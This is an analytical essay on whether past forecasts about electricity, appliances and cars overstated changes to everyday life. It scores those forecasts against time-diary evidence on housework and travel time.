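# Do forecasts of transformative technology overstate changes to everyday life?

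## How a forecast about daily life can be checked

Electric power, the car, television, the internet and the smartphone each prompted forecasts of how ordinary life would change. People would do less housework, work shorter weeks, have more company or less, and be happier or more miserable as a result. Researchers can now compare many of those forecasts with surveys of how people spent their days and how they felt about their lives, to see whether the forecasts overstated the change. The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies, researchers and governments are making similar claims about it, and nobody can check most of them for years. If earlier forecasts nearly always overstated the change, that is a reason to discount the new claims, but discounting them all equally would be a mistake if earlier forecasts sometimes understated it or mainly got the dates wrong.

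### What a forecast is about

A forecast about a technology may concern what a device can do, how many people will adopt it, what those people will then do with their day, or how they will feel. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. In rural Kenya, for example, nobody doubted what mains electricity could do. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) offered households connections to the grid at various prices, and far fewer wanted one than policymakers had anticipated. Households that did connect used very little power, according to the version published in 2020. IGC's *The social and economic impacts of electrification* reports that the effects on households' economic and social lives were limited about 18 months after connection.

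In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked American predictions from those years and found that they were significantly less accurate about the effects of technologies than about the technologies themselves. In *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, Anderson and Stoneman (2009) point out that the telephone's inventors did not have private conversation in mind, and that callers took it up for that purpose, often against official notions of "proper use".

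Current statistics on AI need the same sorting. In the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey, one in four American workers said they used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). That figure measures adoption, not whether those workers went home earlier or liked their work any better.

### How a forecast misses

The crudest error a forecast can make is to get the direction of a change wrong, as when a machine expected to save time ends up taking more of it. More often the direction is right but the size or the date is wrong. A forecast can also concern the wrong part of life. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey 2008) recounts the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's argument that household appliances took much of the drudgery out of housework without reducing the hours. If Cowan was right, a forecast that appliances would give people more free time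 would have been wrong, and it would also have missed that the work became less arduous.

For size there is a simple measure, the realised share:

realised share = measured change ÷ forecast change

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster in 1950 predicts that a new kind of oven will cut the average adult's cooking by 10 hours a week, from 14 to 4, by 1970. If people in 1970 cook for 10 hours a week, the measured change is 4 hours. The realised share is the measured change divided by the predicted change, 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, so the forecast overstated the change. If they cook for 2 hours, the share is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, and the forecast understated it. If they cook for 16 hours, the share is −2 ÷ 10 = −0.2, and the negative sign means that cooking time moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. The same calculation works for warnings about unwelcome changes.

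Now suppose that people still cook for 12 hours a week in 1970, and that the figure reaches 4 only in 1990. The realised share is 0.2 in 1970 and 1.0 in 1990. The forecaster was right about the size of the change, but it came twenty years later than forecast. The forecast would have misled anyone who built houses without kitchens in 1965, and the 1970 share would have misled anyone who concluded from it that the oven would never matter. A realised share should therefore be reported with its date.

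Adoption also affects the share. If only half of all households buy the oven, and cooks in those households save 8 hours each, the average saving across all households is 4 hours. The share is again 0.4, although households with the oven saved most of the time forecast. The measure doesn't work for two kinds of forecast. A forecast of "no change" would mean dividing by zero, and a forecast about the wrong part of life leaves out the change that did occur.

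### Measuring a day

The realised share is only as accurate as the measurement in its numerator, and asking people how they spend their time, the obvious way to measure it, works poorly. To answer "How many hours a week do you do housework?", a person must decide what counts as housework, remember every episode, estimate the length of each and add them up, all within a few seconds. Ramey cites studies in which people estimated their weekly hours for one activity after another, and the totals ran from 187 to 250 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

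The alternative is a time diary, a record of everything a person does in a day, in order. Diarists need only recount what happened next, and because the entries must add up to 24 hours, they cannot overstate one activity without understating another. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) describes an American study that used both methods on the same people. Women estimated 32 hours of housework a week but recorded 17 in their diaries, and men estimated 23 but recorded 10. Counting chores that people did while doing something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours, and asking about "yesterday" instead of "last week" did not shrink it. Other comparisons found much smaller gaps. Kan (2008), as reported in *Contrasting Stylized Questions of Sleep with Diary Measures*, found that recall exceeded diaries by 0.79 hours a week for women's chores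 and 1.96 for men's. The size of the error depends a good deal on the survey, which is a reason to be wary of recall.

People overestimate their paid work by less, about 5 to 10 percent, but the overestimate has varied. Robinson and colleagues put it at 1.3 hours a week in 1965, 6.2 hours in 1985 and 2.4 hours in 2003–07. Someone who tracked the American working week through recall alone would have seen nearly five hours of growth between 1965 and 1985 that the diaries do not show. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs objected that the gap between recall and diaries is regression to the mean: people who report an extreme figure on one measure tend to report a less extreme one on the next, even if neither measure is biased. That can explain why the gap is widest among people who say they work 60 or 70 hours, but it cannot easily explain the gap of about three hours that Robinson and colleagues found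 in the average for all workers.

Diaries have errors too, because people forget and fill the gaps with what they usually do. Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019), in *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, tested diaries' accuracy by having 148 adults in Oxfordshire keep one for a day while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. Among the 131 people with usable records, average times in the diaries and on camera differed by less than 10 percent for eight of ten kinds of activity. Individuals' diaries matched their camera records less closely, with significant differences in four of the ten, but a forecast about society can usually be checked against averages. The volunteers were far better educated than the British public, so diaries may be somewhat less accurate for the general population.

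The worst mismatch in that study was for eating, which took 54 minutes in the diaries and 72 on camera, largely because people eat while talking, reading or checking email. Such overlap makes screen use hard to study. The volunteers watched television for 64 minutes a day as a main activity, and for 101 minutes when Harms and colleagues included the time it accompanied something else.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), the largest current source for the United States, records only people's main activities, except that it also counts childcare done alongside something else. Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people during 2025 and asked each about the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. If someone scrolled through a phone while watching television, the survey counts only one of the two activities. The 2025 data include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November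 because a government shutdown stopped the interviews.

The evidence for the years before 1965 is thinner, because no American diary study from that period sampled the whole nation, and mistakes in it can reverse the verdict on a forecast. The economist Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' housework fell by around 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced his figures to the wrong table in a 1917 dissertation, which included the hours of servants and other family members, and to the assumptions of an activist who had conducted no study. Her own estimate of the fall, up to 1965, is six hours. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same tasks, but they are still very far apart. If a forecast had promised a saving of 40 hours, the realised share would be about 1.05 by Lebergott's estimate and 0.15 by Ramey's.

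### Measuring how people feel

Wellbeing has no equivalent of the 24-hour limit, so researchers depend on what people report. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets standards for official statistics, separates a person's judgement of their life from their feelings at a particular time. The judgement is called life satisfaction, and a typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report ranks countries using a similar question, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best. By 2023, close to 90 percent of OECD countries had official data on life satisfaction. Interviewers usually measure feelings, or mood, by asking whether a person felt enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. The OECD advises this short recall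 period for much the same reason that diaries are more reliable than weekly estimates. It also recognises a third component, the sense that one's life is worthwhile, which countries still measure in different ways.

Mood depends largely on the day's events, while life satisfaction follows the circumstances of a person's life as a whole. A gadget could plausibly brighten most evenings without changing people's 0-to-10 rating of their life satisfaction, so a forecast that people "will be happier" can be scored only if it is clear which of the two is meant. People also use the scale differently, so one person's 7 can be another's 8. The OECD acknowledges this but still judges the data meaningful. Comparisons over decades may also miss an improvement because people get used to it and drift back towards their old rating.

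### Separating a technology's effect from a trend

Measuring a change accurately does not show what caused it. Ramey's six-hour fall in housework coincided with the spread of electricity, running water and appliances, but the number and ages of children, together with housewives' rising education, can account for all of it. A forecast that housework would fall by six hours would score a realised share of 1, but the same fall would not confirm a forecast that appliances would save six hours. Forecasters seldom make clear which of these two claims they are making.

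Anderson and Stoneman call the usual way of thinking about technology the "snooker ball model", in which a technology strikes existing behaviour and sends it in a new direction. They looked for such changes in diaries from four developed countries and found that time spent on work, socialising, reading and television had barely changed over about twenty years in which the internet and mobile phones spread. This is good evidence against a large effect on everybody, but weaker evidence against any effect, since a flat average can hide one group doing more and another doing less, or two influences that cancel out.

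A single country's happiness trend also cannot settle whether smartphones made people less happy. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, people under 25 rated their lives 0.86 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). But under-25s grew happier over the same years in 85 of 136 countries, and smartphones spread in those countries too. Smartphones may have done harm in some places and not in others.

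A natural experiment provides better evidence of cause, because chance or policy gives a technology to some people before similar others. Facebook opened to American colleges at different dates, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the staggered arrival to estimate its effect on students. To take an invented example, if students' mental health scores fell by 3 points at colleges that had just received Facebook and by 1 point over the same months at colleges still without it, the 1-point fall common to both would presumably have another cause, and the estimated effect of Facebook would be the remaining 2 points. The study found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. The method assumes that scores at both sets of colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and it requires a comparison group that doesn't yet have the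 technology. Nobody could repeat the comparison today, because billions of people now use social networks (American Friends of Tel Aviv University, *TAU study finds evidence of Facebook's negative impact on mental health*).

A randomised experiment avoids that assumption by using a lottery to decide who gets the technology, so the two groups differ only by luck. The Kenyan result comes from such an experiment, which makes it stronger evidence than an anecdote about poor households. But eighteen months is a short time in which to buy appliances or start a business, and IGC adds that unreliable supply, red tape and lack of credit may have held the benefits down. Nearly everyone already has phones and social media, so researchers typically pay some people to stop using them. This measures what happens when one person quits while their friends continue, which may differ a good deal from life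 in a society that never had the technology.

### Choosing which forecasts to test

People mostly remember forecasts that came spectacularly true or failed spectacularly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, while writers who think it hopeless list a few badly wrong ones. Either list can be accurate and still show nothing about forecasts in general. A fair test needs a rule for choosing forecasts, set before anyone looks at the outcomes, such as including every item on a published list. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel graded all one hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967.

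Choosing which technologies to study raises the same difficulty as choosing which forecasts to study. Electricity, the car, television, the internet and the smartphone all caught on. Forecasts of daily life with inventions that never reached the shops have a realised share of about zero, and a history that covers only successful technologies leaves them out. That should make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

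Many old forecasts are also too vague to grade. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which is easy to check, with a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The 1964 forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and most of their forecasts can't be compared with a simple alternative, such as a continuation of the existing trend. "People will cook less in twenty years" deserves little credit if cooking time was already falling.

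The rule must also deal with forecasts that have not come due. Suppose a forecast gives household robots a 20 percent chance of reaching most homes by 2040. If they do so by 2030, the question closes early and is counted, but otherwise it stays open and is left out. A tally taken in 2030 will therefore include too many events that happened early, making the forecasters look too cautious even if their odds were perfect. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) found this distortion in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 of 2,018 events had due dates after the data were collected, yet including them raised the apparent rate at which forecast events happened by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann recommends leaving out every forecast whose due date has not passed, even when the outcome is already known. For AI, that excludes the striking predictions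 for 2030 that have already come true, along with the ones that still look far off.

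## Electricity and housework

Electric power is the oldest of the five technologies, and the boldest forecasts about its use at home concerned women's time. In October 1912 the inventor Thomas Edison told the magazine *Good Housekeeping* that the housewife of the future would be "neither a slave to servants nor herself a drudge". Her home would need less attention, and electricity would free much of women's energy for "broader, more constructive fields". Rutgers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future* reprints this interview with others, which include forecasts that can't be checked, such as his 1914 prediction that in a million years people would no longer go to bed. The 1912 forecast has no date or number of hours, but it can be roughly tested. If it was right, housewives ended up spending less time on the home and doing less heavy work in it, and more women worked elsewhere.

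Companies and magazines made more specific promises. General Electric announced in 1918 that a vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it doesn't quit, get drunk or demand higher wages, as Ruth Schwartz Cowan recounts in *Less Work For Mother?* (*Invention & Technology*). In 1920 the *Ladies' Home Journal* said appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week, including 8.5 hours on meals and 7.75 on cleaning, dishwashing, washing and ironing. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) describes that article and several later promises. Christine Frederick, an American expert on household efficiency, advised sellers in 1929 to ask whether each device gave the housewife more leisure. A Dublin appliance shop of the 1930s told the "Mistress of the Home" that she would be free to rest and read. A 1933 German book on electric cooking,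 by Hildegard Margis and Mechthilde Raetsch, made a more modest promise, that the cook would no longer have to watch the pot and could do other housework while dinner cooked.

Many of these forecasters had something to sell. ETHW's *Electricity and the Housewife* describes how corporations, advertising agencies and women's magazines hired women to promote the new devices to other women. Some advertisements appealed to guilt. One for electricity, quoted in Her Half of History's *The 20th Century Housewife and Beyond* (2022), said that the successful mother does not give sweeping the time that belongs to her children. Governments joined in during the 1930s. The United States set up an Electric Home and Farm Authority to lower the cost of electricity and appliances, and a major motive was to spread the use of washing machines, according to Bryce's *Mothers, Electrified*. Some people thought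 electricity had already changed housework. In January 1930 a newspaper columnist signing as B.E.S. wrote that without it women would still be bound to "the drudgery of a thousand petty tasks".

### Timing the laundry

For a single task, the forecasters were right. In 1945–46 the US Rural Electrification Administration had 12 farm wives wear pedometers while doing their laundry with and without electrical equipment. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports the results for one of them, Mrs Verett. Without electricity, a 38-pound load took her about 4 hours to wash and 4.5 hours to iron. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a water system with a heater, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing 1.75 hours. Her total time fell by about 70 percent, to under 2.5 hours, and the distance she walked fell from well over a mile to 665 feet.

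The study's detailed figures come from only one woman and appeared in *Electrical Merchandising*, a magazine for the appliance trade. She used a gas-powered washing machine in the "before" test, so the saving for a woman with a washboard was probably larger. The most important limit is that the test held the amount of laundry fixed, but in practice it changed. According to Cowan's Invention & Technology article, the average time spent on laundry was 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. If Mrs Verett's saving was typical, the amount of laundry must have risen nearly fourfold for the hours to stay so steady.

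### Did housework shrink?

In 1974 Joann Vanek argued in *Scientific American* that full-time housewives spent about as many hours on housework as they had in the 1920s. Her evidence came from diaries funded by the federal Purnell Act of 1925, in which more than 3,000 housewives across the country, most of them on farms, recorded their activities for seven days. Ramey reviewed the original reports and found that, apart from two small outlying samples, the averages ran from 47 to 56.5 hours a week, with a mean of about 52. They differed little between farm and town or between decades. In the first national study, in 1965, housewives averaged 51.8 hours.

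In the 1920s, women who had electricity and plumbing did about as much housework as women who had neither. Ramey estimates that the difference was practically zero, with a margin of error of three or four hours either way, so a modest saving is possible. Similarly, in small Mississippi towns in 1943, black and white housewives both spent about 53 hours a week on housework, although only 2 of the 39 poorest black households had a kitchen sink.

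The opposing view, that housework collapsed, relies heavily on Lebergott's estimate that it fell by 42 hours a week. Lebergott misread one of his sources, John Leeds's dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families in 1912–14. The housewives reported working 56 hours a week themselves, and servants and relatives brought the household total to 102. His other source, the activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, had assumed a 12-hour day of housework for a hypothetical example. Greenwood and colleagues used Lebergott's series to show time spent on cooking, laundry and cleaning falling from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, and Adamopoulou and colleagues repeated both numbers in 2024. Ramey coincidentally also estimates 58 hours for married housewives in 1900, but her figure includes childcare, shopping and household management, and it fell only to 43.5 by 1975.

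Ramey's estimate for 1900 is a projection, since no usable diaries exist from that year. She used diaries from the 1920s to work out how housework varied with a woman's circumstances. A baby under one added 17 hours a week, a youngest child between one and five added 7, and having no high school education added 6. She then applied those amounts to the families recorded in each census. This method assumes that appliances made no difference, so it cannot prove this. It does pass two checks, however. It gives 52.5 hours for 1960, close to the 51.8 that diaries recorded in 1965, and 56.7 hours for 1910, close to the 56 that Leeds's housewives reported.

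Ramey estimates that women aged 18 to 64, with or without jobs, did 46.8 hours of housework a week in 1900, 40.9 in 1965 and 29.3 in 2005. Men's hours rose from 3.9 to 16.8 over the same period. Housework per person, counting children and the old, rose from 16.4 to 18.5 hours, mainly because children, who do little of it, fell from 40 to 25 percent of the population. Half of the fall for women came between 1965 and 1975, well after most homes had acquired electricity, running water and the main appliances. Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more to reduce housework than the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement, but she cannot separate their effects with her data.

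### What counts as housework

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define housework. Ramey measures home production, meaning unpaid work that a household could pay someone else to do, including childcare and shopping. The table below shows her breakdown of housewives' weekly hours. The subtotal for routine housework is the sum of her first three categories, and the columns do not sum exactly because of rounding.

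| Hours a week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | All housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Laundry, ironing, sewing and mending | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| **Routine housework** | **44.4** | **40.7** | **32.9** |
| Care of children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel, other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
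| **All home production** | **51.7** | **52.4** | **51.8** |

Routine housework fell by 8 to 12 hours, depending on the starting group, and the other work grew by almost exactly as much. Vanek was therefore right about the total, although cooking and laundry did shrink. For *Housework now takes much less time* (2016), Gershuny and Harms recovered many of the original diaries of 1924–32 from the US National Archives and compared them with modern ones, whereas Vanek had worked from published tables. Among rural women, routine housework fell substantially over 85 years while childcare and shopping grew. Gershuny and Harms present this as a refutation of Vanek. It does refute the idea that appliances left women cooking and cleaning for as long as ever, but the paper's title is true only if childcare and shopping are not housework. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, also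 concludes that the answer depends on the definition of housework.

Women did not clearly see the shift from cooking to child care as an improvement. In one survey from the 1920s, 55 percent of farm wives named cooking as the task they enjoyed most, while 13 percent named child care. Laundry and cleaning came near the bottom, and in later surveys women ranked household management about as low as laundry.

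The table also shows that the vacuum cleaner did not reduce the time housewives spent cleaning, which stayed at about 9.5 hours. If Cowan is right that washing clothes took a steady six hours a week, most of the time saved on clothing must have come from sewing and mending, presumably because families bought more of their clothes ready-made. Even under the narrow definition of housework, the time spent fell by at most 12 hours between the 1920s and 1965, which is too little to support Lebergott's claim.

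### Where the saving went

Some of the labour that appliances saved had been done by servants. The number of domestic servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew from 20.3 to 24.4 million. Restrictions on immigration then cut the supply of servants further. Ramey estimates that servants' work, averaged over all households, fell from about eight hours a week in 1900 to one hour by 1950. A wife in Muncie, Indiana, told researchers in the 1920s that "my labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid". Laundresses and commercial laundries also lost business to the home washing machine. A housewife could therefore end up doing more work herself even when a machine saved a great deal of labour, because someone else had done that work before.

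Standards also rose. Cowan describes men giving up detachable collars, so that whole shirts needed washing, and housewives changing two sheets a week instead of one. By her account, the average housewife of the 1980s washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. The economist Joel Mokyr, whom Ramey discusses, argues that people were learning about germs and nutrition in the same decades, which gave them a reason to want cleaner homes and better meals regardless of the machines. Early machines were not always easier to use. One home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student's back and found that vacuuming a carpet used more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom, though vacuuming got the carpet cleaner.

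Ramey's model explains how cheaper appliances could leave hours of housework unchanged even without any change in servants or standards. A household divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure, and uses appliances and its own labour to produce meals and clean clothes. The effect on hours depends on how easily appliances can replace labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of appliances, the household's appliances per hour of housework rise by ε percent. The elasticity is high for a machine that does the job almost unaided and low for one that still needs somebody to sort, load, fold and iron.

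Her equation for the split between paid work and housework has this form, where a and b are positive constants:

paid hours ÷ housework hours = a + b × (wage ÷ appliance price)^(ε − 1)

When the price of appliances halves, the wage buys twice as many, and the second term is multiplied by 2^(ε − 1). This multiplier is about 0.71 when ε is 0.5, 1 when ε is 1, and 2 when ε is 2. The results below are for an invented household that starts with 35 hours of each kind of work, with both terms at 0.5.

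| ε | Second term after the price halves | Paid hours ÷ housework hours | Housework | Paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35 | 0.85 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1.5 | 28 | 42 |

Cheaper appliances therefore move time from housework to paid work only if ε is greater than 1. If ε is below 1, they move time from paid work to housework, because clean clothes become cheaper to produce, the household wants more of them, and each extra load still takes labour. Total working time is 70 hours in every row because, under the preferences Ramey assumes, cheaper appliances never increase leisure. Other preferences would allow more leisure, so the model shows only that appliances did not have to bring the leisure that advertisers promised.

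Ramey roughly estimates from American data that ε is 0.8, but she calls this merely suggestive because the data have statistical problems. In a second comparison, which is easier to interpret, wages rose about sixtyfold relative to appliance prices between 1900 and 2005, while the ratio of paid hours to housework hours hardly changed.

### Appliances and women's jobs

Edison's forecast that women's energy would go into broader fields looks more accurate at first. The share of married American women in the labour force rose from 24.8 percent in 1950 to 50.1 percent in 1980, and Greenwood and colleagues attribute much of the century's increase to appliances. In their model, families decide when to buy the new equipment and whether the wife takes a job as appliance prices fall and the gap between men's and women's pay narrows. The model produces a rise of 51 percentage points in women's participation.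 Better and cheaper appliances alone account for 28 of those points, and the narrowing pay gap alone accounts for 10. The rest comes from the two together, because women respond more to better pay once housework takes less time.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the new equipment needs fewer hours of labour than the old, which Vanek and Cowan dispute, and that households do not respond by doing more housework than the machines require. Ramey cites earlier work by three economists who traced the result to this rigid technology and to the assumption that a woman either works fixed hours or not at all. Cowan thinks women took jobs because they needed the money. She says appliances facilitated the change, by making it possible to hold a job and run a home without ruining one's health, but did not cause it. Others point to changing social norms and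 new kinds of work, a view that Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* contrasts with the appliance explanation.

Evidence from outside the United States gives some support to the claim that appliances helped more women take jobs. Cavalcanti and Tavares, in *Assessing the 'Engines of Liberation'* (2008), found that lower appliance prices led more women to work, and tried to rule out that women's employment was driving the purchases. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (2025), found that the share of women in work in Peru rose as the price of imported appliances fell. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, but the case for some effect on employment is stronger than the case for a large effect on total housework.

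Jobs also reduce housework, which makes the American figures harder to interpret. In 1965 women with jobs did 26.8 hours of housework a week and women without jobs did 51.6, so the average was bound to fall as more women took jobs. By a simple calculation from Ramey's figures, if the share of women with jobs had stayed at its 1965 level, women's weekly housework would have fallen by about 8 hours by 2005 instead of 12.

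### Electrification in poorer countries

The American record does not separate the effects of electricity from those of the other changes of the period, but later programmes in poorer countries come closer. The randomised experiment in Kenya covered 150 rural communities. Connecting to the grid normally cost $398, in a region where most people lived on less than $1,000 a year. Lee and colleagues found that cutting the price by 57 percent raised the share of households that connected by less than 25 percentage points. They estimated that households valued a connection at about a fifth of what it cost to build. Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found no meaningful effect on economic outcomes, health or education, including children's test scores. The discount was temporary, so some households may have wanted electricity but been unable to raise the money in time. Larger effects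 could also take longer than 32 months to appear.

Studies from India suggest that the effects of electricity depend on both time and local conditions. *Long-term Gains from Electrification in Rural India*, by van de Walle, Ravallion and colleagues, found significant gains in consumption over 17 years for households that acquired electricity, and some effect on neighbours who had none. The result depends on assumptions about how households with and without electricity would otherwise have fared, because the study was not an experiment. *Fracking, Farmers, and Rural Electrification in India*, by Fetter and Usmani, used a natural experiment. The Indian programme used population thresholds to decide which villages got power, and at the same time the American fracking boom raised the price of guar, a local crop, by nearly 1,000 percent. Electrification significantly increased employment outside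 farming in the guar-growing belt but had no detectable effect on work in the rest of the country, so it seems to have helped people take up an opportunity that already existed.

A few studies measure women's time directly, and their findings are closer to the old forecasts. In rural Bangladesh, Gupta, Khan and Negi found that women in homes with electricity spent less time on domestic work and care, and more on leisure and farming. In India, *Who Benefits Most from Rural Electrification?* reports less time spent collecting firewood and more time studying for both boys and girls, although richer households got most of the benefit. Households with electricity differ from their neighbours in other ways, so these comparisons may overstate electricity's effect. Connecting an Indian village to the grid added only about one week of non-farm self-employment per woman over ten years, according to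 a summary from the LSE.

### Scoring the forecasts

The *Ladies' Home Journal* forecast of 1920 is the easiest to score because it is numerical. It was for a family of four, close to the average household size of just over four in the 1920s and 1965 diary samples. The share of the forecast change that occurred ranges from almost nothing to 0.8, depending on whose hours and which tasks are counted, and up to what date. The figures below are Ramey's.

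| Measure | Hours a week before and after | Fall | Realised share of 18.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town housewives, all home production, 1920s to 1965 | 52.4 → 51.8 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Town housewives, routine housework, 1920s to 1965 | 40.7 → 32.9 | 7.8 | 0.42 |
| Average woman aged 18–64, all home production, 1920 to 2005 | 44.5 → 29.3 | 15.2 | 0.82 |
| Average woman plus average man, all home production, 1920 to 2005 | 48.4 → 46.1 | 2.3 | 0.12 |

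The magazine's forecast was about a family's housework, mostly cooking, cleaning and laundry, so 0.42 is probably the fairest score. That score is somewhat too high because it includes savings that came from ready-made clothes and packaged food, and somewhat too low because the town housewives of the 1920s already had some of the appliances. The forecast was too high in every row, though the third row comes close after 85 years.

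Edison's forecast was more accurate about the nature of housework than about its hours. Cowan, who doubts most of the claims for appliances, agrees that they removed a great deal of drudgery, and Mrs Verett's pedometer illustrates how much. Housewives did stop depending on servants, as Edison and General Electric had predicted, but they took over much of the servants' work. The forecasts of rest and leisure were the least accurate, though total leisure also depends on paid hours and is a separate question. Margis and Raetsch expected the cook to use her free hands for other household tasks, which is closest to what the diaries show. The advertisement about sweeping correctly predicted that mothers would give more time to their children, but that time came from cooking and clothes rather than from cleaning.

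All of these forecasters expected the change to come from machines, but Cowan argues that some of the largest reductions in housework came from medicine. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles could need a month of care in bed, and one with pneumonia could need six months. A mother with a full-time job put her children's health at risk. In 1903 Edison predicted great advances in preventing disease, but in his 1912 forecast about the housewife he credited only electricity and "other mechanical forces".

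## The car and time spent travelling

Cars made travel much faster, and people have mostly responded by travelling further, just as households washed more when appliances made each load of laundry much quicker. The average person spends a little over an hour a day travelling, in rich and poor countries alike. Several early forecasters predicted that cars would lead to suburbs, but few predicted the deaths or the traffic jams.

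### What forecasters expected

In July 1899 *Scientific American* overstated how pleasant cars would be, predicting "clean, dustless and odorless" streets, silent rubber-tyred vehicles and relief from much of the strain of city life. That October the *Literary Digest* badly understated how many cars there would be, predicting that the horseless carriage would never become as common as the bicycle.

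The fullest early forecast came from the English novelist H. G. Wells (1902) in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, when cars were rare and smelly. Wells expected a quiet, clean engine "very speedily". People would own or hire motor carriages that could cover 300 miles in a day and stop wherever the passenger liked. Because horses held up motor buses, the buses would get private roads with smooth surfaces, opposing traffic kept apart, and bridges instead of crossroads. He imagined an English reader learning in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of these roads. He was right about the design but decades too early. Germany built its motorways in the 1930s, and Britain opened its first in 1958.

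Wells's boldest claim was that people would live much farther from their work. He assumed that a worker would spend at most two hours a day travelling to and from work, and calculated how far a city could spread from its centre. On foot the limit was about four miles, and with horses seven or eight. At thirty miles an hour it was thirty miles, which gives a city of more than 2,800 square miles. He thought that by 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. Prosperous families would move out first, for gardens and country air. Shops, schools and doctors would gather in smaller towns around them, and the telephone would let some businessmen work from home.

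Later forecasters made similar promises. Henry Ford's company said in 1922 that people would solve the problem of the city by leaving it. Futurama, Norman Bel Geddes's exhibit for General Motors at the 1939 New York World's Fair, showed visitors a model of America in 1960. Its motorways had fourteen lanes, cars travelled at up to 100 miles an hour, and radio signals kept them a safe distance apart.

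### An hour a day

Wells called the suburban train ride a "daily tax of time" that faster travel could reduce. But in the 1970s Yacov Zahavi, a transport researcher working at the World Bank, compared surveys from many cities and concluded that travellers spent between 1.1 and 1.3 hours a day on the move, whatever transport they had. In *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994), the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti rounded this to an hour and attributed it to instinct. He argued that people want a large territory but also want to be safely home at night.

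The table compares the distances covered by a walker and a driver who averages 40 km/h, assuming that each travels for half an hour from home and half an hour back.

| | Distance in an hour | Furthest point from home | Area within reach | Time to cover the walker's 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, 5 km/h | 5 km | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 60 minutes |
| By car, 40 km/h | 40 km | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 7.5 minutes |

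A forecaster who assumed that people would keep going to the same places would expect the car to save them 52.5 minutes a day. If people still travel for an hour a day, they save no time and the realised share is zero, but they can look for a house, a job or a shop in an area 64 times as large. Wells had done the same calculation with two hours, which he treated as a maximum, whereas Marchetti treated his one hour as an average.

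Marchetti's historical evidence that people travel about an hour a day is weaker than his arithmetic. He noted that no ancient walled city was more than 5 km across and that Berlin's radius grew from 2.5 km in 1800 to about 20 km in the age of the car. But nobody recorded how long Berliners travelled in 1800. He assumed they travelled for an hour and inferred their speed from the size of the city, so the match between speed and size cannot confirm that assumption.

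Modern surveys provide a better test. *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption* (Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues, 2025) combines time-use and labour surveys from 43 countries with a total of 4.4 billion people. People travelled for an average of 1.27 hours a day. About 1.11 hours of that was personal, and the rest was the working time of drivers, pilots and others who travel for a living. The total showed no significant trend with income, even though average distances range from less than 10 km a day to more than 150 km. Time spent on farm work, by contrast, falls from about 1.5 hours a day in poor countries to a couple of minutes in the richest. City traffic moves roughly 50 percent faster in rich countries than in poor ones, according to *The Fast, the Slow, and the Congested*, a study of more than 1,200 cities. If people in rich countries travel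 faster for about as long, they must use most of the extra speed to go farther.

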